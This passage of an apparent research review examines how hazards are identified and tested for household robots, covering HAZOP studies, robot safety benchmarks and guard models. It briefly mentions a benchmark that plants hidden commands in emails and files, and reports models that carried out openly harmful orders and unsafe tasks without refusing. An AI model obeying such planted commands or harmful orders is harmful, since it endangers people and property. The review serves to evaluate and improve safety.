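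Suppose a tester has ten tests and five faults for the tea robot. Testing each fault twice at a standard setting gives 100% coverage but may reveal only five kinds of failure. A second tester picks tests at random and never delays the arm, so coverage is 80%, but happens to try the heavy mug at three different weights. With 100 extra grams the robot lets go late, with 300 its wrist sags and tea runs over the rim, and with 600 it drops the mug. If the other three faults reveal one kind of failure each, the second tester has found six kinds with less coverage.

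Something similar may have happened with EAST. In a separate experiment, Tian and colleagues applied EAST's checks to 480 unfiltered candidate tests. The 389 valid tests revealed 38 kinds of failure, compared with 27 from 515 valid tests in the main comparison. EAST probably found fewer kinds in the main comparison because it chose less varied settings, rather than because of its checks. However, the two experiments used different candidates, and the paper doesn't test this explanation.

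EAST also wasted tests on one fault, a changed gripper command. In the published counts, every other fault that the team tried always gave a valid test, so this one must have been involved in all 85 of EAST's invalid tests and in the 11 combinations for which it never had a valid test. EAST fixes its whole sequence of tests in advance, so it repeated this fault in all five rounds. A tester with a worksheet can make the same mistake by returning to a cell that the simulator can't reproduce, just to complete the table.

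The gap between 27 and 39 is a rough measure, because Tian and colleagues give no margin of error and two signatures may be slightly different versions of one hazard. Also, not every violation is dangerous. In one run, the team changed the instruction from putting the container on the plate to putting the plate on the container. The robot released an object too far from the right position, which counted as a violation but in a kitchen might only mean a badly placed bowl. It later completed the original task.

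For household robots, the most important limit is that all three methods drew on the same eight faults. Tian and colleagues also ran 600 tests with the simulator's own random changes to the scene and recorded no safety failures, but they counted a run as a safety failure only if the robot met the danger the test targeted. None of the methods could get credit for finding an entirely new hazard. The six tasks also don't involve people, so the tests couldn't show whether a robot would scald someone.

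EAST therefore shows that a systematic suite can cover a known set more evenly than random choice, but not that it finds more hazards than a person would. Its fixed rules don't represent hand-listing well, because a person writing 50 tests for the microwave task would get bored and try something else. A practical approach is to use the worksheet to give every cell a test, then use the remaining tests to vary the settings within each cell.

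### What HAZOP misses in chemical plants

Industrial engineers have used HAZOP for long enough to check its results against accidents. In *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis* (1985), Suokas had separate analysts examine the same systems and compared their findings with those of other methods and with real accidents. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) summarises the results for HAZOP.

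| Measure | What it is a share of | Result for HAZOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | Hazards that any method in the experiment found and that HAZOP is meant to find | 89% |
| Validity | Hazards in accident reports | 71% |
| Reliability | Hazards that anyone in the experiment found (the result is for one person or team) | 50% to 100% |

The 89% excludes anything that HAZOP isn't designed to look for, so the 71% is more useful for preventing accidents. The lowest reliability figure came from counting deviations and permanent weaknesses as well as hazards. Even so, a method that gives such different results when different people use it is less systematic than its worksheet makes it look. Suokas describes HAZOP's search as closer to a rule of thumb than to an algorithm, and Menon and colleagues treat the guide words in EHAZOP as starting points that participants can interpret in several ways.

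The results are worse for hazards that involve people. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a database. They judged which causes analysts would have identified by applying HAZOP, FMEA or two other methods to the whole plant. The methods would have identified 55% of the causes overall, including 66% of physical causes, 49% of human ones and 33% of those in management and the flow of information.

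These figures combine four methods and rest on the researchers' judgement of what an analysis would have found. The pattern is still worrying for homes, where most serious hazards involve a person. One of the hardest causes to identify was an operator misjudging the state of the plant, which is much like a robot taking a sleeping person to be awake. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that HAZOP and other older tools rest on assumptions about accidents that no longer cover the role of computers and people. She has a stake in this argument because she developed STPA as an alternative, but Suokas and Pyy's results give it some support.

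Accident investigations provide more dramatic evidence, but it is harder to interpret. *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (2009) uses investigations by the US Chemical Safety Board to show how misapplied analyses leave hazards undetected or unappreciated. MacGregor, in *Results Matter*, reports that the work covered 21 major incidents with 39 deaths, and that the most common problem was failure to identify a credible cause. However, accidents are a biased sample. Suppose a HAZOP team finds 95 of a plant's 100 hazards and engineers remove those 95. Every later accident would come from the remaining five, so investigators would always find a hazard that the team missed, even though the team found most of the hazards.

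Comparing two teams avoids this bias. Caseley and colleagues compared the hazard lists of two companies competing to supply the same vehicle-mounted British military equipment. Both companies used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects, and they spent 344 and 350 hours on closely related safety work. Halfway through, one had listed 45 hazards and the other 33, excluding hazards from features the customer later dropped. Only 22 of the 56 different hazards were on both lists. At the end, the lists had 40 and 41 hazards, with 35 in common.

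The capture–recapture estimate of hazards that neither company had found fell from about eleven to about one. That is probably too optimistic, because companies that use the same methods are likely to miss the same hazards. Different auditors also matched the lists each time, and the second may have been more generous. Still, the halfway result is a good reason not to rely on one team's early list. Some of the omissions were ordinary hazards, such as excessive vibration for one company and inadequate ventilation for the other.

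The companies also disagreed about how severe the hazards were. They gave 23 of the 35 shared hazards the same severity, but in two cases one company called a hazard negligible and the other called it catastrophic. Some of the disagreement came from differences in the designs, such as one company's use of more toxic materials. Two teams at a household robot maker could likewise disagree about severity if one assumed lukewarm tea and the other assumed tea straight from the kettle.

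Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, reports better agreement from experiments at several sites. Two expert teams studied the same unit, their findings overlapped by 80%, and each missed 5% of the major accident scenarios that the other found. The consultancy is paid to run such studies, so it has an interest in good results, but experienced teams working from detailed drawings may well agree that closely. A home has no equivalent of those drawings, so two teams could imagine quite different living rooms before they reached the first guide word.

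### One systematic method against another

MacGregor compared three real HAZOP studies of oil and gas facilities with Process Flow Failure Modes (PFFM), a method that resembles a cross between FMEA and HAZOP. In PFFM, an analyst follows the material through the plant and asks what happens if each component fails or an operator makes a mistake. The analyst fills in many of the causes before the meeting, and the team adds any that are missing. Across the three facilities, the HAZOP worksheets contained 822 causes and the PFFM worksheets contained 1,682.

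Most of the difference came from a unit that heats heavy oil to break it into lighter products. PFFM listed 1,470 causes for that unit and HAZOP listed 688. After MacGregor removed matching causes, 1,024 remained on the PFFM list and 95 on the HAZOP list. The PFFM study also took less meeting time, an estimated 10.1 days instead of 12 for the same equipment.

MacGregor's comparison does not show that HAZOP misses half of all hazards, because a cause is not the same as a hazard. For the tea robot, worn wiring, a flat battery and an overheated motor could be three causes of one dropped mug. MacGregor also promotes PFFM, and the comparison was uneven. PFFM had a complete team review at only one facility. At the other two, MacGregor compared a HAZOP meeting with PFFM worksheets filled in beforehand from the drawings.

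The reasons for the omissions are more useful than the totals. Some teams considered the failure of individual pumps and valves and assumed that this covered a power cut, which can stop several of them at once. A team assessing a tea-making robot could make the same mistake by considering camera failure and gripper failure separately, without asking what happens if one loose cable causes both. Tiredness may also have caused some omissions. In the first section of one facility, the HAZOP team found 23 causes, compared with 24 identified with PFFM. In the last section, the team found two, compared with ten.

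People with local knowledge found things that the prepared PFFM worksheets lacked. At a gas well, the HAZOP team listed forest fires and hailstorms, and at another site, people who ran or maintained the equipment raised special maintenance problems. For a household robot, a parent could point out that a toddler always runs to the kitchen when the kettle clicks off. Hand-listing can draw on this knowledge, which a method based only on the robot's design can't replace.

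A study can also cover one phase of operation thoroughly and omit the rest. Tew and Bridges (2017), in *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis*, estimate that most industrial analyses cover less than 10% of the hazards during startup, shutdown and maintenance with the plant running. They work for Process Improvement Institute, which sells more complete analyses, so the figure needs some caution. But the tea worksheet has this gap. Its four steps run from filling the mug to releasing it, and none covers an owner cleaning the gripper or a frail person trying to lift a robot that has fallen over.

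Computers can reduce the effort of identifying hazards, but they haven't removed the need for people. Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, describe an automated system from around 2000 in which people judged only 10% to 30% of the scenarios correct and useful, though the developers of other systems claimed much better results. Taylor (2017), in *Automated HAZOP revisited*, drew on more than 30 years of experience and found that combining automated and manual analysis significantly improved the quality of studies, with a smaller saving in effort. Pasman and Rogers also cite Paul Baybutt's critical review of HAZOP's many weaknesses, and recommend learning from near misses after the plant opens. Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, found that these methods still depend on the quality of people's imagination.

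None of this shows that hand-listing does better, because the industrial studies compared HAZOP with accidents, other teams or other formal methods, but not with people who just wrote a list. If HAZOP catches 71% of the hazards in accident reports, an informal list might catch 40% or 75%. The lower figure seems more likely to me for complicated equipment with hidden interactions. The difference between HAZOP and a list could be smaller for a living room, which most people know much better than an oil refinery.

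### Guide words for driverless vehicles

Driverless vehicles are closer to household robots than chemical plants are, because they move among people and have to interpret what they see. Engineers have adapted guide words for these vehicles. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) notes that the HAZOP standard has no guide words for an automated vehicle's specific tasks. Guiochet points out that there is no systematic method for writing new ones, so the result depends on the expertise of the people who adapt HAZOP.

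Guide words alone don't produce complete test scenarios, because the same vehicle mistake can have different consequences in different situations. Braking too late might be harmless on an empty road and deadly near a crossing. *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (2020) therefore argues for systematically combining possible malfunctions with driving situations. Even one type of road has too many situations for people to examine by hand, so the paper proposes filtering the combinations first to keep experts from repeatedly evaluating the same hazardous scenarios.

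The same approach would help with the tea robot. An early release, a slippery handle and a false weight reading can all make the robot drop a mug into someone's lap. Experts could rate that accident once and keep all three causes as separate tests. But the filter has to preserve differences that matter. If it treats all seated people the same, it might merge the case of an adult who can jump out of the way with that of someone who can't move their legs.

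The argument for combining situations and malfunctions is mainly about scale, and it doesn't include a count of the hazards that experts would have missed with an ordinary list. The review *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* found that no automated approach could cover the real world completely. Expert-based approaches could in principle include the elements that the automated ones lacked, but they are limited by what people know and can't produce scenarios in large numbers. The reviewers also used expert knowledge to identify the missing elements, so they could have overlooked the same things as the experts.

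Household robots probably need the combination of expert lists and automatic generation even more than cars do. A car mostly does one job, but a household robot might carry soup, fold a blanket and help someone out of a chair within an hour, and each job can injure people in different ways. A generator can combine those jobs with wet floors, pets and poor light much faster than a person can. But someone who has cared for a frail parent is more likely to know that the parent says "I've got it" before taking hold of anything.

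## Whether robots recognise hazards that nobody listed

Even the best combination of expert lists and automatic generation will miss some hazards, so a household robot will eventually meet one that none of its tests included. Its chance of recognising that hazard probably depends on how much the hazard differs from the ones in its training.

### Degrees of novelty

Suppose a manufacturer has trained its robot on one hazard, hot tea spilling from a mug onto an awake adult's lap. A new hazard can differ from this one in several ways.

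| What is new | Example | What the robot has to work out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instance | The same mug tips over someone else's lap in another armchair | That this is the same situation from a different angle |
| Object | A bowl of soup tips over the lap | That soup can be as hot as tea |
| Physical mechanism | The robot lifts a pan lid and steam burns someone's face | That heat can injure people without a spill |
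| Category of harm | The kettle contains descaling solution | That a drink can poison as well as scald |
| Setting | In a school laboratory, the robot puts a mug of tea among open chemicals | That an ordinary action is dangerous among unfamiliar things |

The boundaries between these categories are partly a matter of judgement. If a robot lets go of a mug in a sleeping person's hand, the hazard could count as a new instance of spilling tea, or as a new mechanism because the mug falls when nobody is holding it. A new setting can also contain either familiar hazards or new ones. Testers should therefore decide how to classify each hazard before they see the results.

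A high score on new instances is weak evidence of how a robot will perform on the later rows of the table, because many different rules would produce that score. The robot may have learned that heat injures people, or only that it should stop when a mug tilts above a lap. With either rule it would pass a thousand tests with tilting mugs, but only the broader rule would help it recognise steam as a hazard.

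Performance can also vary greatly between categories. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-VL-32B, a general-purpose VLM, judge whether a robot's task was safe. It caught every unsafe task involving fire, electricity or privacy, 93% of those that could injure someone, 75% of those that could contaminate food and 73% of those involving chemicals. It caught none of the tasks that would damage or lose someone's property. If the benchmark had left out property, the model would have averaged 90% across the other six categories, and the results would not have shown this failure. Each category probably contains only a few tasks, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between property and the other categories is very large.

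### Why "unseen" is hard to prove

A manufacturer can check that a hazard was absent from its robot's safety training, prompts and rules, but usually not from the underlying model's *pretraining*, the earlier stage in which the model learns from an enormous collection of text and images. That collection almost certainly includes burn-prevention leaflets and parents' stories about steam, and it may include published safety benchmarks and their answers.

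If a robot keeps steam away from people's faces because its model's training data described steam burns, the source of that knowledge hardly matters, since the owner still benefits. Memorised benchmark answers are a bigger problem because they raise the score without making the robot safer in a real kitchen. Testers can reduce this risk by creating scenes after the model's training has ended and keeping them private.

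Even when testers have the training data, they have to decide how similar a test hazard can be to a training hazard and still count as new. *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared each of its test hazards with the closest one in its own training data, using software that scores how similar two descriptions are in meaning. At a strict threshold of 0.85, only 9% of the test hazards had a match, and the researchers concluded that the vast majority were new. But 55% had a match at 0.7 and 90% at 0.6, so the share counted as new fell from 91% to 10% as the threshold was lowered. The comparison also didn't cover the pretraining data of the model the researchers started from.

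For these reasons, "held out from safety training" is a claim that testers can support, while "never seen before" usually isn't.

### Danger in the instruction and danger in the scene

An instruction to throw a knife at someone is dangerous in any situation, but "hand her the tea" is dangerous only in some, such as when she has fallen asleep. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) defines this difference formally. Let *I* be the instruction, *K* the robot's general knowledge and *O* what it observes. The function *h* equals 1 if its inputs are enough to conclude that the task is unsafe, and 0 otherwise.

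- Danger evident from the instruction: *h*(*I*, *K*) = 1
- Danger visible only in the scene: *h*(*I*, *K*) = 0 and *h*(*I*, *K*, *O*) = 1

In one test, a user asks the robot to turn on a switch. The switch powers a soldering iron resting on a wooden desk, so following the instruction could start a fire, but the instruction gives the robot no reason to look at the desk.

Sun and Zhang tested three recent OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. Each ran inside Codex, a program that lets a model write and run code, and controlled a simulated robot arm. The benchmark has 36 tasks. The published percentages imply that 17 are ordinary requests with a hidden danger, like the soldering iron, and the rest involve malicious users or hidden commands in emails and other files.

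| Model | Ordinary requests that ended unsafely | Refusals or warnings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 12 of 17 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 13 of 17 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 16 of 17 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 14 of 17 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 17 of 17 | 0 |

In the remaining runs, the model tried to do the task and failed. More reasoning seems to have made GPT-6 Astra better at finishing the task but not more careful.

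These results are alarming, but they don't show that the models failed to notice the dangers. The models also carried out openly harmful orders, such as writing a prohibited slogan, and never refused one. A model that obeys such orders might well notice a soldering iron and go ahead anyway. The leading closed models accepted almost no harmful requests in EmbodiSafety, but that test only asked them questions about pictures. Alt found that some models behave less safely when they control a robot arm. Sun and Zhang don't give a separate score for dangers visible only in the scene.

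The researchers also gave GPT-6 Astra five tasks on a real arm, with one run each. When asked to wipe a green object, it rubbed a wet tissue over a bare computer memory module that was clearly visible to its wrist camera. It also poured water over a circuit board. The instruction printed with the pictures was to pour the liquid onto the circuit board, so the danger was clear from the words alone, although the paper presents it as visible only in the scene.

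### The same movement in a safe and an unsafe task

If a robot fails to put a power bank on a hot stove, it may have recognised the fire risk or just dropped the power bank. Chen and colleagues designed HazardArena to distinguish these cases. In its 51 scenarios, each unsafe task has safe versions that need almost the same movement, such as putting the power bank on a tray instead of the stovetop. A robot that completes the safe version but does not attempt the unsafe one has probably recognised the danger.

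The main tests used ten pairs of tasks and four VLAs, the models that produce movements directly. The researchers trained the VLAs on 1,000 demonstrations, all of safe tasks, so this training included none of the hazards in the test. As the VLAs got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the unsafe ones. The best of them, π0, eventually completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the unsafe ones in simulation. In 61% of the unsafe runs, it reached at least the point just before the harm became hard to prevent. A tester who counted only completed accidents would have missed almost half of these runs.

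Chen and colleagues repeated the test on a real robot arm, with a soft mannequin as the baby. The arm completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the unsafe ones, so clumsiness prevented more accidents than any recognition of danger did. In the hand-over task, it gave the mannequin the object in 89% of runs when the object was safe and in 82% when it was dangerous.

The researchers then added examples in which the robot approaches the objects and withdraws instead of completing an unsafe task. The real arm's rate of completed unsafe tasks fell to 0.4% (two of 500 runs), while its success on safe tasks stayed about the same. However, the refusal examples had the same scenario structure as the tests, so the robot may have learned to avoid only those particular hazards. In simulation, most of the remaining failures were in pairs where the safe and unsafe versions were easy to confuse. Chen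 and colleagues conclude that the training can teach a robot to match surface patterns instead of judging safety.

HazardArena also provides little evidence about whether robots recognise dangers that are visible only in the scene, because its safe and unsafe versions differ in the instruction as well as the objects. The instruction "Place the phone onto the cooktop" suggests danger even without an image. Qwen3-VL-32B caught 92% of the unsafe tasks from the text alone and 24% from the image alone. The lower score is unsurprising, since a picture of a phone and a cooktop doesn't show what the robot is about to do. A test closer to the example of the sleeping person would keep the words "hand her the tea" in both versions and change only whether her eyes are open.

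### EMBGuard: a guard trained on seven types of risk

A manufacturer can add a *guard*, a separate model that checks each action before the robot carries it out. Choi and colleagues chose the risk types for their guard, EMBGuard, by studying the World Health Organization's classification of injuries and a US database of injuries treated in hospitals. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks also draw on hospital injury reports. Like the accident reports in ICAT, these records contain few accidents that only a robot would cause.

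EMBGuard covers fire, electricity, falls, cuts, crushing, contamination and toxic chemicals. The researchers divided these hazards into 24 patterns, wrote five to ten examples of each, and had GPT-5.1 produce more. They varied the scene and the action separately. In one example, a plant stands above a power strip. Watering the plant is risky, moving the power strip is safe, and watering the plant is safe once the power strip has been moved. These variations make the guard less likely to classify every power strip as dangerous. The full training set has 15,100 image-action pairs.

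The definition of fire risk mentions injury from heat, but its three patterns cover only flames, hot surfaces igniting something, and appliances overheating. None describes hot liquid scalding a person, so for EMBGuard the hot tea would be a new physical mechanism within a listed category.

The researchers tested the guard on 563 generated images held out from training and on 329 real photographs that they took themselves. Training raised the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model from 58.3% to 71.2% on the generated images, but only from 47.3% to 54.3% on the photographs. Of the photographs, 179 show a risky action, so a guard that always answered "risky" would score 54.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on the photographs, with 58.4%. The photographs show the same seven risk types as the training data, so these weak results are for new instances and objects, not new categories of risk.

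People did much better than the models on the photographs. On a balanced sample of 40, four students averaged 85.6%, compared with 55.5% for GPT-5.1 and 50.5% for EMBGuard, which is about the score expected from random guessing.

A robot can also correctly detect that a scene is risky but misidentify the hazard. When EMBGuard correctly classified a photograph as risky, it identified the actual hazard only 14.6% of the time. Such mistakes can lead the robot to take the wrong precaution. For example, a robot that mistakes the hazard for a wet floor might walk around a puddle but still put the mug into a sleeping person's hand. In another experiment, planners chose a suitable precaution in 90.4% of cases when the guard identified both the type of risk and the hazard correctly, but in only 28.4% when it got both wrong.

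Choi and colleagues also tested the guard on 59 tasks from IS-Bench, Lu and colleagues' simulated household benchmark, which was not used to build the training set. The figures marked "about" in the table are calculated from the other published rates.

| Guard | Risky steps flagged | Safe steps wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 57.2% |
| EMBGuard, 2 billion parameters | about 77% | 60.0% |
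| EMBGuard, 4 billion parameters | about 72% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 70.8% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2% | 29.0% |

The larger EMBGuard did about as well as Qwen3-VL-32B, which has eight times as many parameters and no special safety training. Its smaller size is useful for a robot with a small computer on board. But only about one step in six was risky, so roughly three out of four of the guard's warnings were false alarms. The comparison also leaves out the small Qwen model that EMBGuard started from, so we can't tell from it how much the safety training helped on this benchmark. The general models in the table are now old, and newer ones may do better.

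IS-Bench has different authors and images from EMBGuard, but many of its hazards are familiar. In one task, the robot has to wipe a sink that has an electric blender in it, which is similar to the example of the plant and the power strip. Good results on such tasks would not show whether EMBGuard can recognise hazards that arise through new mechanisms.

### EnvTrap: two independently generated hazards

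*EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) made a more serious attempt to test a guard on hazards outside its training. The researchers had trained the guard, a VLM, to predict whether an action would have a dangerous result. For the new test, they had GPT-5 propose ways a different layout could make a harmless task dangerous. They gave it the task, the available objects and a safe layout, but not their list of hazard types or any training data. They then removed proposals that were too close to the training data and finalised the tasks before running the guard.

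Two hazards remained. In one, an object sits in the gap of a drawer and falls when the robot opens the drawer. In the other, an object stands in the path of a door that the robot is pushing. Three VLAs each attempted both tasks 20 times with the guard and 20 times without it, for 120 runs per condition.

| Result | Without guard | With guard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous outcome in the hazardous layout | 101 of 120 (84.2%) | 29 of 120 (24.2%) |
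| Task completed safely in the safe layout | 76 of 120 (63.3%) | 67 of 120 (55.8%) |

The guard prevented most of the accidents, with a fairly small drop in completed tasks. This is better evidence of transfer than a test on another version of a familiar scene would be, because the researchers did not change the guard or its prompt after seeing the new hazards.

However, 120 runs of two hazards are much less informative than one run each of 120 hazards. A guard that recognised only half of all new hazards would still recognise both of a randomly chosen pair a quarter of the time. Liu and colleagues claim only that the guard transfers to new instances of tasks, since its training already included moving parts that hit nearby objects, as the door does. The drawer also resembles a training hazard in which the robot pulls away an object's support, so neither hazard tests the guard on a new category,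 such as poisoning.

### Missing knowledge, poor perception or unused knowledge

If a robot puts a cup of hot tea into a sleeping person's hand and lets go, it may have failed to recognise that this is dangerous, failed to detect that the person was asleep, or recognised both and let go anyway. A tester can check these possibilities separately. The tester first describes the situation in words and asks the robot's model whether letting go of the cup is safe, then shows the model a picture of the scene and asks whether the person's eyes are closed and their fingers are around the handle. If the model answers correctly both times but the robot still lets go, the robot has failed to apply that information when acting.

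In *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models* (2026), Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues made a similar comparison for chemistry, biology and physics laboratories. They turned written scenarios into *scene graphs*, which list the objects in a scene, their condition and how they relate to each other. For the tea task, a scene graph might include "person: eyes closed", "mug: full" and "mug resting on open palm". An image generator then produced pictures from the graphs. After checks by people and an AI model, the dataset had 1,207 pictures of 362 scenarios.

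The researchers asked seven models whether each scene was hazardous. They measured the answers with the *F1 score*, which is high only if a model catches most hazards and raises few false alarms:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of hazardous scenes that the model detects, and precision is the share of its warnings that are correct. The table shows four of the models. The correct scene graphs in these results describe the objects without labels such as "flammable".

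| Model | Picture only | Picture, with the model writing its own graph first | Correct graph only | Picture and correct graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

All four models identified hazards much better from a correct description in words than from a picture, so missing knowledge can't explain most of their errors on these scenes. Adding the picture to a correct graph made the results slightly worse.

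Poor perception is the most natural explanation, but the graph also leaves out irrelevant details, because it includes only the objects needed to describe the scenario. A photograph of a living room contains hundreds of details, and a description that mentions the person's closed eyes has already picked out the important one. A fairer comparison would use a graph of everything in the room, including the curtains and the dog. The models may also have seen the written scenarios during pretraining, since these came from an existing benchmark, while the pictures were new.

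Gemini 3 Pro's high score for pictures should also be read with some caution. Chakraborty and colleagues used the same model to choose which generated pictures to keep, so the selection may have removed some that the model could not easily interpret.

Writing a scene graph first helped three of the models in the table but not Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers also trained small models to write a graph and pay attention to the relevant part of the picture. This training raised Qwen3.5-2B's F1 score from 0.35 to 0.81 on new scenarios from the same dataset. On real photographs, the trained model detected seven of the 13 hazardous scenes, up from one, with no false alarms among the eight safe scenes. This suggests that models can be trained to observe better, though 21 photographs are too few to show how well this transfers to real scenes.

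Other evidence from laboratories also suggests that perception limits hazard recognition. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models on 164 tasks, using pictures from cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists. The models tended to overlook transparent glassware and focus on solid, high-contrast objects. A tea robot could have the same trouble with a glass mug. Sharper images helped, and close-up views from the wrists were especially useful for judging hazards. Models that identified more of the unsafe factors in a scene also judged high-risk tasks more accurately, although a generally better model would probably do better at both.

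LABSHIELD's best-known result is an average drop of 32 percentage points between multiple-choice questions and more open ones, in which the model has to identify the hazards and write a plan. Both scores come from laboratory scenes, so the drop doesn't show what happens when a model moves from homes to laboratories. GPT-5.2 fell from 76.4% to 53.7%, while people fell only from 92.0% to 87.3%. The two scores measure different things, so the size of the drop doesn't mean much by itself. Still, people did well in both formats, while the models did much better when they were given a list of possible answers, which a household robot doesn't get.

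The open answers also show why it is hard to give credit for unlisted hazards. GPT-5.2 named 70% of the unsafe factors that human annotators had listed, but only 42% of the factors it named were on the annotators' list. Most of the others were probably false alarms, but some may have been real hazards that the annotators overlooked, and a score based on a fixed list counts those as mistakes. Experts could review a sample of the extra answers without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

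There is also good evidence that models don't always use the safety knowledge they have. When Sun and colleagues removed the explicit safety rules from the prompt, two models' safety scores fell substantially, although their knowledge was presumably unchanged. CAPSafe found a gap between recognising hazards and avoiding them even when models had complete written descriptions, so errors in visual perception can't explain it. Chen and colleagues suspect that training a VLA to produce movements can suppress or bypass its knowledge of safety. Their evidence is indirect, because a separate judge model, rather than any of the VLAs, recognised the hazards.

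Missing knowledge may matter more for some types of hazard. Choi and colleagues found that general models over-report fire, electricity, falls and cuts, which are often visually obvious, and under-report crushing, contamination and chemicals. They attribute this to the models' weak understanding of causes and of how events unfold. But a raw-chicken stain on a chopping board is hard to see, so poor perception could contribute too.

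Some hazards aren't visible. A camera can't show that a person's fingers are numb, and descaling solution looks like water. Better perception of the scene won't help with these hazards, so the robot has to recognise when to ask a question or check something, such as the contents of the kettle.

### A proposal: withhold whole guide words and mechanisms

None of these studies separates new instances from new mechanisms and categories clearly enough to show how far a robot's hazard recognition extends. HAZOP's guide words could help because they divide hazards into groups. The following design is a proposal, not an existing benchmark.

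The testers would analyse several household chores and turn the results into tests, each with a matched safe scene. Two people would independently label every hazard with its guide word, physical mechanism and category of harm. The testers would then divide the eleven guide words into four groups and train four versions of the same robot or guard, each without the hazards from one group. They would also remove those hazards from each version's prompts and rules, which for a system like SafeGate would mean deleting the matching templates from its library.

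The testers would run every test on every version. Only one version would have been trained without the hazards under "before", such as letting go before the person has a firm hold, so the testers could compare it with the other three on the same test. If they trained only one version, a low score on the withheld hazards might just mean that those hazards were harder.

Several guide words can lead to the same accident, so withholding one from training isn't enough. The robot can drop the mug because it lets go too soon ("before") or because the mug is half full and lighter than expected ("less"). A version never trained on "before" could still learn about dropped mugs from "less". The testers should therefore repeat the experiment, withholding whole mechanisms, such as every hazard in which an object loses its support, and then whole categories, such as every burn.

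The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Robot | Included hazards recognised | Withheld hazards recognised | False alarms in safe scenes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 92% | 86% | 8% |
| B | 95% | 48% | 7% |
| C | 97% | 95% | 70% |

Robot B performs best on the listed hazards if false alarms count against it, but it has mostly learned to recognise those particular hazards. Robot C appears to recognise almost every hazard because it treats most situations as dangerous. Robot A would be the best choice for a home, even though it scores lowest on the listed hazards.

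The testers should also run a version with no safety training. If it already recognises 85% of the steam hazards, the knowledge probably came from pretraining, and the testers would learn little about robot A's safety training from its score of 86%. They can't use this design to prove that a hazard was absent from pretraining, but all the versions start from the same model, so the differences between them must come from what the testers added or withheld.

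The robot should have to name the hazard as well as stop. Otherwise, a robot that stops because it has lost sight of the mug would get credit for noticing that the person was asleep. The testers should record separately whether the robot avoided the accident.

About 60 distinct hazards would give testers an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recognition from 90% to 70%. Repeated runs of the same hazard would not count towards the 60. The tea task alone is unlikely to provide that many for each mechanism, so testers would need to include other tasks, such as cooking, cleaning and helping someone out of bed.

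Training several versions should be affordable for a small guard like EMBGuard, which was trained on eight graphics processors, but it would cost far more for a large VLA. A company that buys its model from someone else may only be able to withhold hazards from its own prompts and rules, which would give weaker evidence.

The withheld hazards would still come from the testers' worksheet, so they are only a proxy for hazards that nobody thought of. If the robot does badly on them, it will probably do badly on unlisted hazards too. A good result is less conclusive, because the unlisted hazards may be stranger than anything on the worksheet.

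Accidents and near misses reported after a robot goes on sale would provide a more realistic test. Engineers could recreate each new incident and check whether the current version of the robot recognises it. They would have to do this before adding the incident to the training data, because after training it becomes another hazard on the list.
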